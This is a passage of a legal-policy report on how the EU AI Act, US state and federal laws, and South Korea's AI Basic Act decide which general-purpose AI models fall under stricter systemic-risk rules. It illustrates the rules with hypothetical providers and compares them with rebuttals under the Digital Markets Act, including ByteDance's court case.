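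The first three criteria measure what went into a model, so they will usually count against designating one below the compute threshold. Birch, for example, put in less than its larger competitors. An unusually good data set could count in favour of designation, but there is no agreed measure of quality. The Commission's case for designating Birch's model would therefore depend mainly on the last four criteria. The criterion on types of input and output, for which the annex gives biological sequences as an example, matters most for specialised models. Commentators have discussed ESM3, a protein model, and DeepSeek's language models as candidates for designation, though ESM3 would first have to count as general-purpose.

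### The presumption of reach

Criterion (f) contains a second presumption, which the Commission must apply. The basic fact is that a model has been "made available to" 10,000 or more registered business users based in the EU, and the presumed fact is that its reach gives it a high impact on the EU market. Unlike the compute presumption, this one does not put a model into the strict class, because high impact is only one factor in the overall assessment.

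The words "made available to" are ambiguous. If a cloud platform with 10,000 European business customers adds Birch's model to its catalogue, the model might meet the criterion on its first day, before anyone has used it. Or the criterion might count only businesses that register for the model itself. The annex also does not say how a provider can rebut the presumption. The Commission has to hear Birch before designating its model, so Birch could presumably show that most of the accounts are dormant, but it would have to produce that evidence itself.

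*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure actual use. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, so someone who only reads an article that a chatbot wrote does not count. Companies that offer a model would report three monthly figures: registered users who sent more than a set number of requests through a website or app, unique internet addresses where users do not register, and users who sent requests through an API, the interface through which other software calls the model. The regulator would add up the figures from every company offering that model.

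Röttger and colleagues leave the thresholds open because nobody knows the distribution of users until companies report it, and they suggest collecting data for several months first. They expect that the reporting threshold would be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies, and that reach might become relevant to systemic risk when a model has millions of users. Their measure would therefore be more useful for criterion (g), which has no numerical threshold, than for the presumption in (f). If Birch has 12,000 registered European business customers but only 900 used the model last month, the presumption applies on a literal reading, although the study's method would record little business use.

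The study rejects easier measures such as downloads and social media mentions, which indicate popularity but not how many Europeans use a model in a given month. It also rejects surveys, because people often do not know which model, let alone which version, is behind the product they use. Accurate figures therefore have to come from the companies. The study does not consider whether the Act allows the Commission to demand these figures. Outside experts wrote the study, so it does not represent the Commission's position.

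Designating a model for its reach is also open to a legal objection. Röttger and colleagues are concerned mainly with bias. A model with a slight political slant may have little effect on one user but a considerable effect on public opinion when millions use it, even if the model is far from the frontier. But the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, so the Commission lets providers rebut the compute presumption by showing that their models lack them. Birch could argue on the same basis that a popular but ordinary model cannot present systemic risk. The Commission's best answer is that Article 51(1)(b) refers to capabilities "or an impact", and that Birch's argument would leave those three words without effect. Recital 111 also treats reach as a separate ground. The Commission probably has the stronger argument, but a designation based on reach alone would be easier to challenge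 than one that also relied on test results.

### The scientific panel's alert

The Commission can begin a designation under Article 52(4) on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, dates the panel's appointment to 1 June 2026, ten months after the rules on general-purpose models began to apply. The panel has the maximum of 60 members.

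Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send an alert if it has "reason to suspect" either that a model poses a concrete identifiable risk at EU level or that the model meets the conditions in Article 51. Suspicion is a much lower standard than the finding the Commission needs for designation. The panel must still give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name the provider's point of contact.

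Article 52(4) oddly mentions only alerts about a concrete risk, although alerts about the conditions in Article 51 are the ones that concern classification. The omission should not prevent a designation, because the Commission can act on its own initiative without an alert from the panel.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members, 31 of the 60, to issue an alert. The AI Office can ask the panel for more information. Once the alert is complete, the office has two weeks to decide whether to use its investigative powers or close the alert. The panel therefore cannot force the Commission to investigate or designate a model.

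The panel can ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider if at least a third of its members, 20 of the 60, support the request. The AI Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. Only the member in charge of the task and up to two contributors may see the confidential information, so at least 28 of the 31 members needed for an alert would have to vote without seeing it. This is workable when the panel only has to decide whether there is reason to suspect something, but it makes an alert weak support for the Commission's own finding.

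### Obtaining evidence from the provider

The Act does not state who bears the burden of persuasion in a designation under Article 52(4), or what standard of proof applies. The Commission should bear the burden, because it is imposing new duties on a company that has no duty to prove anything. Recital 111 supports this, since it allows designation "if it is found" that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. If the evidence about Birch's model is evenly balanced, the Commission has not made that finding and Birch stays outside the class.

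Birch, however, holds much of the evidence. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation the Act already requires and for any additional information needed to assess compliance. The standard documentation for a general-purpose model includes its parameters, training data, compute, and kinds of input and output, which covers criteria (a) to (d). But the Act requires providers to document evaluation results only for models already in the systemic-risk class, and the standard documentation does not include user numbers. Birch's documentation would therefore contain the least information about the criteria on which the Commission's case depends.

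The Commission can request more information, but the purpose of the request matters. It can demand Alder's hardware records to check whether Alder broke the duty to notify. Birch may be meeting all its duties, and its user numbers or internal test results might be irrelevant to compliance. If asked for them, Birch could object that the Commission is investigating whether to impose new duties, a purpose Article 91(1) does not mention.

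An alert helps the Commission with this problem because Article 90(2) then allows it to use its powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter", which may be whether a model meets the conditions in Article 51. Since the Commission does not need an alert to designate a model, the alert's main value to it may be access to evidence.

Testing raises a similar difficulty. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model to assess the provider's compliance if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate the systemic risks of models "with systemic risk". Birch's model is not yet in that class, and the Commission wants to test it to find out whether it should be. The Commission could again rely on Article 90(2), since an alert about a possible systemic-risk model would achieve little if the AI Office had to classify the model before examining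 it. Birch could reply that Article 90(2) lets the Commission use its existing powers only within their existing limits. The Commission's reading makes more sense of the alert procedure, but the text does not settle which reading is correct.

Where the European Commission has the power to evaluate a model, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request the model's weights and source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can request every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the company does not learn which tests the evaluators ran, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The evaluation power applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's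 *Article 92*. For the previous year, the Commission could designate a model but could not compel a provider to open it for testing.

The Commission can test a model that is on sale without special powers. It can buy access to Birch's model like any other customer and run public benchmarks, although the provider's filters may hide some capabilities. If a model is open-source, the Commission can download the weights and test it without filters. But it may have less documentation from the provider, because the Act exempts many open-source providers from the documentation duties unless their models are in the systemic-risk class.

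The Commission can therefore probably meet its burden on capabilities when a model is publicly available and ordinary tests show that it performs as well as the leading models. This will be harder when a provider offers the model only to selected customers. Reach may be harder still to prove, even for a popular model, because much of the use may take place through cloud companies and apps that host it. Article 91 allows requests only to "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned", so it gives the Commission no express power to ask those companies. If Birch does not know how many people use its model through them, it cannot supply the figure either.

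The Commission can fine a provider that withholds access or supplies misleading information, but the Act has no rule that treats a refusal to cooperate as proof that the model is highly capable.

### Hearing, court review and reassessment

Birch has a right to be heard before the Commission designates its model, because Article 41 of the EU Charter covers any individual measure that would adversely affect a person. In its guidelines, the Commission promises a draft decision only to providers whose rebuttals it intends to reject. The 2026 implementing regulation sets out a fuller procedure, with at least 21 days to reply and access to the file, but only for fines. For a designation, the Commission would have to set its own deadline for Birch's reply. Under the regulation, it must take the right to be heard into account when it sets deadlines under the Act, and it may extend them on a reasoned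 request.

Birch can then challenge the designation before the EU courts under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It has two months from notification to do so, plus ten days that the courts' rules add for distance. Bringing the case does not suspend the decision, so Birch has to carry out the systemic-risk duties in the meantime unless the court orders a suspension.

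In court, Birch has to show that the Commission made an error. EU judges generally give the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions and do not repeat the assessment themselves. But in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice required judges to check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes everything relevant, and can support the conclusion. If judges take the same approach to designation, Birch could win by showing that the Commission compared its model, tested with tools, against leading models tested without them. It would be less likely to win by asking the judges to prefer its own tests. The Commission therefore has a heavier burden of persuasion during the designation procedure than in court, where it can defend a close judgement that another official might have made differently.

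Article 52(5) gives providers a separate way to have a model removed from the class. From six months after a designation under Article 52(4), a provider may request reassessment for "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". Birch could do so from August 2028. It might show that the leading models are now well ahead of its own, or that most of its business users have left. The provider has the burden of producing these reasons, and the Commission must take the request into account but only "may" decide to reassess. If it does, it must decide whether the model "can still be considered to present systemic risks", which suggests that it must be able to justify the designation again. If it keeps the designation, Birch can make another request after six more months.

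A provider cannot base a request for reassessment on a mistake in the original decision, because the mistake is not a reason that has arisen since. If Birch thinks the Commission miscounted its users in February, it has to go to court by about April. If it waits for reassessment in August, it will be too late to sue over the designation. Alder cannot request reassessment under Article 52(5) at all, because the Commission designated its model under Article 52(1).

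## Compute thresholds in United States and Korean law

In the EU, a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that the model does not belong in the class subject to stricter rules, and the Commission decides. Three American states set a fixed threshold that developers cannot rebut with arguments about capability. An early version of a California bill let the developer decide whether its model belonged in the regulated class. South Korea treats compute as one condition among several.

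All these laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Alder's planned model exceed the EU threshold but fall well below this one, so we need a larger example. Suppose a company called Cedar has trained a dense model with 500 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The leading models easily beat it on standard tests, and Cedar's specialists find no sign that it could help anyone build a weapon.

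### The executive order of 2023

President Biden introduced the 10^26 figure into American policy with Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. The order defined "dual-use foundation models" partly by their ability to perform tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, but it used compute as a provisional test for the reporting duty. Companies had to report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The reports had to cover training plans, the protection of model weights and the results of adversarial tests.

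A company could not avoid reporting by showing that its model was weak. This mattered little because the order required little beyond reporting, and Cedar would have included its poor test results. The Commerce Secretary could raise or lower the threshold by replacing the provisional figures and regularly updating the conditions. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

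### Fixed thresholds in three states

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, has applied since 1 January 2026. The text in *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Unlike the Commission's guidelines, the definition does not mention compute used to generate synthetic data. New York and Illinois have adopted almost the same wording.

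Cedar cannot use its test results to show that any of these laws doesn't apply to it, because the threshold is a fixed rule, not a presumption. Cedar can dispute only the operation count or another part of the definition, such as whether its model is general enough to be a foundation model. If the state's attorney general sued for a penalty, they would ordinarily have to prove those facts.

The heavier duties also depend on revenue, applying to a "large frontier developer" that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. If Cedar earned $300 million, California would still require it to report critical safety incidents and, when it releases the model, to publish a short transparency report covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. A California State Assembly committee analysis calls this report "high-level". At $600 million,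 Cedar would also have to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise its risk assessments.

A drop in revenue could therefore move Cedar back to the lighter duties even though its model had not changed. Revenue indicates whether a company can afford compliance, not whether its model is dangerous. It also affects enforcement, because in New York and Illinois the main civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. With revenue of $300 million, Cedar would have duties but would not face those penalties for neglecting them.

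Capability matters once the heavier duties apply. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. Cedar could set its own thresholds, test its model against them and report that it falls far short. It would then have little risk to mitigate, but it would still have to publish the framework and review it every year. If its statement about the risk later proved wrong, Cedar would not have broken the rule against misleading statements as long as it had made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances.

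New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. The original Act identified large developers by their spending on compute. The amendment replaced this test with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Under the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. Such a university could therefore train the same model as Cedar for academic research without having any of these duties.

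Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the general starting date. The duty to publish a framework and the annual independent audit start a year later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the framework and transparency rules. The auditor does not decide whether the model should be subject to those rules, so even a perfect audit would not release Cedar from them.

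Illinois lets a developer satisfy the Act by following federal rules that a state agency has designated as equivalent, provided those rules also require independent audits. California and New York allow this substitution only for incident reporting. Cedar would still be regulated in each state, but under a different set of rules.

### Updating the state thresholds

State officials have little power to correct an outdated threshold. By 1 January 2027 and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Any change requires the Legislature to amend the law. Illinois's emergency management agency may recommend updates in annual reports due from 2029, and New York's new office will do the same from 2028. The New York office can also make rules to implement the Act,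 but a rule that set a different compute threshold would contradict the statutory definition.

The criteria California has set for the department favour a compute threshold like the current one. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A capability test does poorly on all three, so the department is unlikely to recommend a right of rebuttal, although it could.

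A fixed threshold can also leave out dangerous models. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be necessary. None of the three states gave its agencies a power like the Commission's to designate a model below the threshold, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations stays outside these laws even if it outperforms every model above the threshold.

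### Self-certification in California's SB 1047

California had earlier considered letting developers make their own case for exemption. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have imposed much heavier duties than SB 53. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed safeguards against theft and misuse and a way to shut the model down.

The early bill covered models above 10^26 operations. According to a California State Senate committee analysis, it also covered models that developers could reasonably expect to have "similar performance capabilities" on common benchmarks. The essay *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains that the comparison was with models trained above the threshold as of 2024. The required level of performance would therefore have stayed fixed, and the law would have covered more models as developers learned to reach that level with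 less compute. Under the EU's definition, the required level instead rises as the most advanced models improve.

A developer could avoid most of the duties by making a "positive safety determination", which required it to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer had to allow a reasonable margin for safety and consider how people might modify the model after training. Hazardous capabilities included helping to create weapons that could cause mass casualties and carrying out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

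This test was easier to pass than the EU's in one respect, because a developer did not have to show that its model was weaker than the leading ones. Even the most advanced model in the world could qualify if it lacked hazardous capabilities. But the test was also harder, because the developer had to exclude the possibility that its model had such capabilities. If Cedar's experts saw a 3% chance that a skilled biologist could turn its model into a useful assistant for making weapons, Cedar could hardly exclude that possibility, even though the model would probably be harmless.

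Cedar would have had to consider the question before training, using forecasts like the ones Alder sends to the Commission. The bill made the determination easier for models behind the frontier. A developer could make it if its model would score lower than a reference model on all the relevant benchmarks and have no greater general capability. The reference model had to either clearly lack hazardous capabilities or already have a positive safety determination. Relying on an earlier determination was risky because one developer's mistake could justify exemptions for others. If Cedar could not make the determination before training, it could test the finished model and try again. The EU procedure does not provide this second opportunity.

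Either way, Cedar would have sent the state a certification under penalty of perjury, explaining the basis for its conclusion. It would not have needed official approval. The bill also protected developers that made a good-faith error if they reported it within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until they complied with the ordinary duties.

If Cedar had certified its model in March, finished training on 1 August and discovered on 20 August that the model could carry out a serious cyberattack, it would have had until 31 August to report the error. The rule gave developers a reason to test their models promptly, but it did not protect a developer that learned of a hazard from customers or outside researchers six months later, even if the original mistake was honest.

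Under this design, if the state disagreed with the developer, the attorney general would have had to sue, even though the developer would have held most of the evidence. It is less clear who would have lost if the evidence was evenly balanced, because American courts often require a party claiming an exemption to prove that it qualifies.

Legislators made the exemption easier to use, then removed it. The April 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) renamed it the "limited duty exemption" and let developers make the determination instead of requiring them to consider it. Under a later draft, reproduced by LegiPlex, developers no longer had to exclude the possibility that a model had a hazardous capability or would come close to one, but needed "reasonable assurance" that it did not and would not. Cedar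 might have satisfied this version despite its experts' 3% estimate.

In mid-2024, an Assembly committee proposed removing the exemption, and the Legislature removed it. The California State Assembly analysis describes this as one of several changes to "clarify and strengthen" the bill. The same package required independent audits from 2028 and let a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027. These changes moved decisions about scope from individual developers to the state. *Thoughts on SB 1047* objects that removing the exemption made the bill more costly without improving safety. Cedar could still have argued that a weak model needed few safeguards, but only in a full safety plan and while carrying out the other duties.

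In its final form, California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The Government Operations Agency would have updated this definition by regulation by January 2027 and annually after that, with the approval of a Board of Frontier Models. The updates would have applied to every developer, so the agency could not have used them to exempt a single developer.

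Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. He objected that it regulated models by their cost and scale instead of their actual risks, and that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the ones it covered. The bill's early version had partly answered these objections, because it allowed harmless large models to be exempted and covered some efficient smaller ones. It would still have missed a narrow but dangerous model that performed poorly on general benchmarks. The exemption might not have prevented the veto, since Newsom also criticised the bill for ignoring where and how companies use their models.

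### Combined conditions in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act imposes safety duties on operators of "high-performance" AI systems. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes these as systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, which suggests that compute alone is enough for a system to qualify.

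Two other law firms describe a narrower class. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* lists compute as one of several criteria, all of which a model must meet, although it mistakenly gives the unit as operations per second. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* gives the other conditions as cutting-edge technology and a risk level that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights. The narrower reading is probably correct, because ZwillGen sets out the complete list of conditions, while Cooley relies on the ministry's notice for the decree.

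On that reading, Cedar's model meets the compute condition but is not cutting-edge, so the duties do not apply to Cedar. Cedar has no presumption to rebut, because exceeding the threshold does not establish the other conditions. If the Ministry of Science and ICT wanted to order Cedar to comply, it would probably have to prove that the model meets all three conditions, since Korean courts generally require an agency to justify its orders. The ministry has fact-finding powers, but Cedar would make the first assessment itself.

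"Cutting-edge" is as vague as the EU's "most advanced". If the evidence leaves real doubt about whether a model meets the description, the Korean ministry has not met its burden of proof and the model stays outside the class, whereas in the EU it would stay inside, at least if the provider bears the burden. A Korean developer can ask the ministry whether its system counts as "high-impact", a separate category based on use in areas such as recruitment and lending. The Act provides no such procedure for high-performance systems, so the developer of a borderline system has to rely on its own judgement.

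Operators of high-performance systems may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life cycle and report on these measures. A wrong assessment costs an operator little. The Act caps administrative fines at 30 million won, about $20,000, and an operator that breaches the safety duties can be fined only if it ignores a corrective order. The government has also announced a grace period of at least a year for fines, and Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that officials may extend it.

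### Federal bills that let an agency change coverage

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to keep a national law's coverage up to date. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit models above 10^26 operations to a federal evaluation programme. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. The Secretary therefore could not add or exempt a model without Congress's approval.

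The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft, keeps the 10^26 threshold. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it also adds a revenue threshold to the basic category of frontier developers. A company below the revenue threshold would fall outside that category, whereas the state laws would still require it to publish a transparency report.

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from July, also sets the threshold at 10^26, but its duty to publish a framework applies only to developers that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. If Cedar had spent $700 million, it would not have that duty. The bill gives an agency more control by letting an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The Under Secretary would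 have to review them at least every two years. A change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and would not cancel earlier obligations.

The Under Secretary could not lower the thresholds. The bill nevertheless requires each one to be set at the level that best separates developers and models that present catastrophic risk from those that do not, taking account of more efficient training methods. If a new method made a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations dangerous, the Under Secretary would need Congress to lower the threshold. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* notes that the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict individual models, but only if they pose an imminent catastrophic risk.

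Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, introduced in the House in June 2026, would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" by regulation and designate the covered models and developers. The bill itself does not set a compute figure. When setting the thresholds, the Secretary would have to give particular weight to whether a model can engage in the conduct that developers must report, such as evading human oversight. Developers would have seven days to report an incident and could face civil penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a violation.

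This bill would let officials designate a dangerous model regardless of its training compute, much as the Commission can. They would also have to justify the designation with evidence about capability or risk. But the bill has no procedure for a developer to have its model's designation removed. Cedar could comment on the proposed regulation, ask the Secretary to amend it, or challenge it in court. It would have a right to a hearing before paying a penalty, but that hearing would be about whether it had failed to report.

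### Comparison of the designs

The table compares the position of a developer whose model has met the compute condition, except for Moran's bill, which does not have one.

| Law or bill | Trigger | Exit route | Decision-maker | Burden | Consequence if covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Rebuttal sent with the notification | European Commission | Provider must substantiate its case | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and security |
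| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | None for a single model | Commerce Secretary could change the conditions | Capability irrelevant | Reports to the government |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | None based on capability; lower revenue reduces the duties | Legislature can change the definition | Attorney general would ordinarily prove compute and revenue | Transparency and incident reports; a framework above $500 million in revenue |
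| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | As in California, with an exemption for university research | Legislature | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement for large developers |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | As in California | As in California | Legislature | As in California | As in New York, plus annual audits of large developers from 2028 |
| SB 1047, early versions | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Self-certification that the model lacks hazardous capabilities | Developer, subject to a lawsuit by the attorney general | Developer certifies; burden in court unclear | Safeguards before training and the ability to shut the model down |
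| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | None for a single model | State agency could update the definition | Attorney general would ordinarily prove compute and cost | Safety plan, audits and the ability to shut the model down |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 operations, cutting-edge technology and significant risk | Failure to meet any condition | Developer first, then the ministry | Probably the ministry, on every condition | Risk management, user protection and reports |
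| AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | More than 10^26 operations | None for a single model | Congress, on the Energy Secretary's proposal | Capability irrelevant to coverage | Federal evaluation programme |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10^26 operations, with revenue and spending tests for the heavier duties | None for a single model | Under Secretary of Commerce can raise the thresholds | Under Secretary must publish the basis for each review | Framework and annual audit for large developers |
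| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Capability or other thresholds set by regulation | No separate procedure | Commerce Secretary | Secretary must justify the regulation | Incident reports within seven days |

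## How companies have tried to rebut numerical presumptions under the Digital Markets Act

The closest decided cases on rebutting a numerical presumption come from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 EU law that imposes special duties on the largest online platforms. The DMA presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it exceeds set financial and user thresholds, but the company can argue otherwise. Since 2023, companies have done so for at least 15 services, and the European Commission has accepted their arguments for 12.

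### The gatekeeper presumptions

Article 3(1) of the DMA sets three requirements that a gatekeeper must meet, and Article 3(2) attaches a presumption to each. The requirements concern a "core platform service", which is any type of service listed in the DMA, such as a search engine, web browser or social network.

| Requirement in Article 3(1) | Figures in Article 3(2) that trigger the presumption |
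|---|---|
| The company has a significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year; and the same service in at least three member states |
| The service is an important gateway for businesses to reach end users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last year |
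| The company has an entrenched and durable position, or foreseeably will soon | The same user figures in each of the last three years |

The DMA's threshold of 45 million end users is about a tenth of the EU's population. The AI Act's presumption about a model's reach also uses the DMA's figure of 10,000 business users, but it counts registered users rather than active ones.

A company that defeats any one of these presumptions avoids designation based on the thresholds, because a gatekeeper must meet every requirement. The company must notify the Commission within two months of reaching the thresholds, and Article 3(5) lets it send arguments with the notification. The Commission then has 45 working days to decide. It may reject arguments that do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions. If the arguments pass that test, the Commission may open a market investigation, which it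 should try to finish within five months. After the investigation, it designates the company unless the company has shown that it falls outside Article 3(1).

Under Recital 23, the Commission should consider only evidence and arguments that "directly relate to the quantitative criteria", such as how far a service exceeds the user figures and how important it is among services of its kind. It should disregard arguments about market definition or economic efficiency.

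Article 3(8) covers companies that fall below the numerical thresholds but still meet the requirements for designation. The Commission has to establish this itself through a market investigation, looking at factors such as network effects and the cost to users of switching. It designated Apple's iPadOS this way in April 2024, and in November 2025 it opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. The Commission has a similar power to designate an AI model below the compute threshold, but under Article 3(8) it may also designate a company on the facts available if the company persistently refuses to cooperate with the investigation.

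### The wording shared with the AI guidelines

The AI Act's rebuttal procedure draws on Article 3(5) of the DMA, and the Commission drew on it further in its AI guidelines.

| Point | DMA | AI Act, Article 52 | AI guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden | The company bears "the burden of adducing evidence" (recital 23) | The provider may present arguments with its notification | The provider bears "the burden of adducing evidence" (paragraph 34) |
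| Aim of the arguments | "to demonstrate that, exceptionally," the company does not meet the requirements | "to demonstrate that, exceptionally," the model does not present systemic risks | To demonstrate that the model lacks high-impact capabilities |
| Test for the arguments | Whether they "manifestly call into question" the presumptions | Whether they are sufficiently substantiated and demonstrate the case | Whether they are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption (paragraph 37) |
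| Result of passing the test | A market investigation | The Commission accepts the arguments | The Commission accepts the arguments |

Paragraph 34 of the guidelines follows recital 23 of the DMA so closely that the European Commission kept the plural "quantitative thresholds", although the presumption in Article 51(2) of the AI Act has only one threshold. The DMA uses "manifestly" as the test for whether a company gets a fuller inquiry, whereas the guidelines use it as the test for whether a provider succeeds in rebutting the presumption.

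### ByteDance's case

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was the first company to have a court rule on its failed rebuttal. According to the EU's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024), ByteDance notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 and argued that TikTok was a video-sharing platform, that it had not met the user thresholds for long enough, and that its circumstances rebutted the presumptions in any event. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July, and ByteDance replied a week later. On 5 September the Commission designated ByteDance as a gatekeeper without a market investigation.

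In court, ByteDance no longer disputed that TikTok was a social network with 125 million end users in the EU in 2022, or that the company's market value exceeded €75 billion. The case was therefore about whether ByteDance's evidence should have overcome the presumptions.

The judges rejected ByteDance's argument that a company could rebut a presumption just by raising doubts or presenting prima facie evidence (evidence that would support a conclusion if nobody answered it). They read the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" as setting a high standard, under which a company's arguments must cast doubt on a presumption with "a high degree of plausibility". ByteDance also complained that the Commission had asked for "convincing" evidence. The judges agreed that the Commission could not require evidence that rebuts a presumption once and for all, but found that it had not done so.

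The General Court described ByteDance as bearing "the burden of proof" and required much more than adequate evidence. ByteDance had wanted a standard close to Thayer's "bursting bubble" rule in the American debate. Recital 23 seems to support that standard, since adducing evidence sounds like a burden of production. The Commission can now cite the judgment when an AI provider argues that the same words in the guidelines require it only to produce some evidence. The court did not decide who should lose if a full inquiry ends with the evidence evenly balanced, because the Commission never opened an inquiry into TikTok.

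The judges were more generous about the kind of evidence a company may use. It need not be expressed in figures, as long as it relates directly to one of the presumptions, and the list in recital 23 is not exhaustive. For the presumption of an entrenched position, the recital mentions only the number of years for which a service has met the user figures, which is nearly the same as the fact that triggers the presumption. The judges reasoned that if no other evidence counted, nobody could rebut the presumption.

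### Why ByteDance's evidence failed

ByteDance offered little evidence for some of its claims. For example, it said that, unlike Meta and Alphabet, it had no "ecosystem" of connected services to draw users in. The General Court of the European Union replied that ByteDance had merely asserted this, though it was best placed to describe its own services and how they fitted together. Even if proven, the claim would not have helped much, because TikTok had reached about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram within a few years without an ecosystem like Meta's.

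ByteDance had data on "multi-homing", which means using several competing services during the same period. About 82% of TikTok's users also used Instagram and 77% also used Facebook, while only 48% of Instagram's users and 38% of Facebook's used TikTok. ByteDance inferred that its users were not locked in and that businesses could reach them elsewhere.

The judges found that this evidence did not distinguish TikTok from other social networks. ByteDance's own figures showed that more than 65% of the users of every network it listed also used two others. If multi-homing (using several networks) were enough to rebut the presumption, almost no social network would be a gateway, although the legislators had expressly included social networks. The judges found it unsurprising that TikTok's users were already on Facebook and Instagram, because those networks were older and larger. The figures also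 did not show how much time people spent on each network, and a business still needed a TikTok account to reach people on TikTok.

ByteDance's evidence about advertising failed because it covered too few businesses. The company presented figures on "registered business users", an optional status it had introduced only in 2022 and only in some countries. The Commission had counted every account that identified itself as a business, a far larger group. ByteDance also gave no information on businesses that reached customers without buying advertisements, for example by posting videos or paying influencers.

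On the third requirement, ByteDance argued that it was a challenger. It said that Meta and Alphabet had copied its short videos with Reels and Shorts, and that many users and advertisers had left TikTok. The judges replied that even more users and advertisers had joined. They added that the DMA aims above all to let companies that are not gatekeepers compete, so competition from two other gatekeepers did not show that TikTok's position was open to challenge.

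ByteDance's turnover in the EU was below €7.5 billion, but this could not by itself rebut the first presumption, because a company can trigger that presumption by either turnover or market value. ByteDance argued that its market value came mainly from China. The judges held that it could use wealth from anywhere to strengthen TikTok in Europe, and that ByteDance had to prove any cultural or regulatory barriers that prevented this. They accepted that TikTok was still at an early stage of earning money from its European users, but relied on its "potential" to earn more soon. The Commission's case therefore included a forecast, based on several years of recorded growth.

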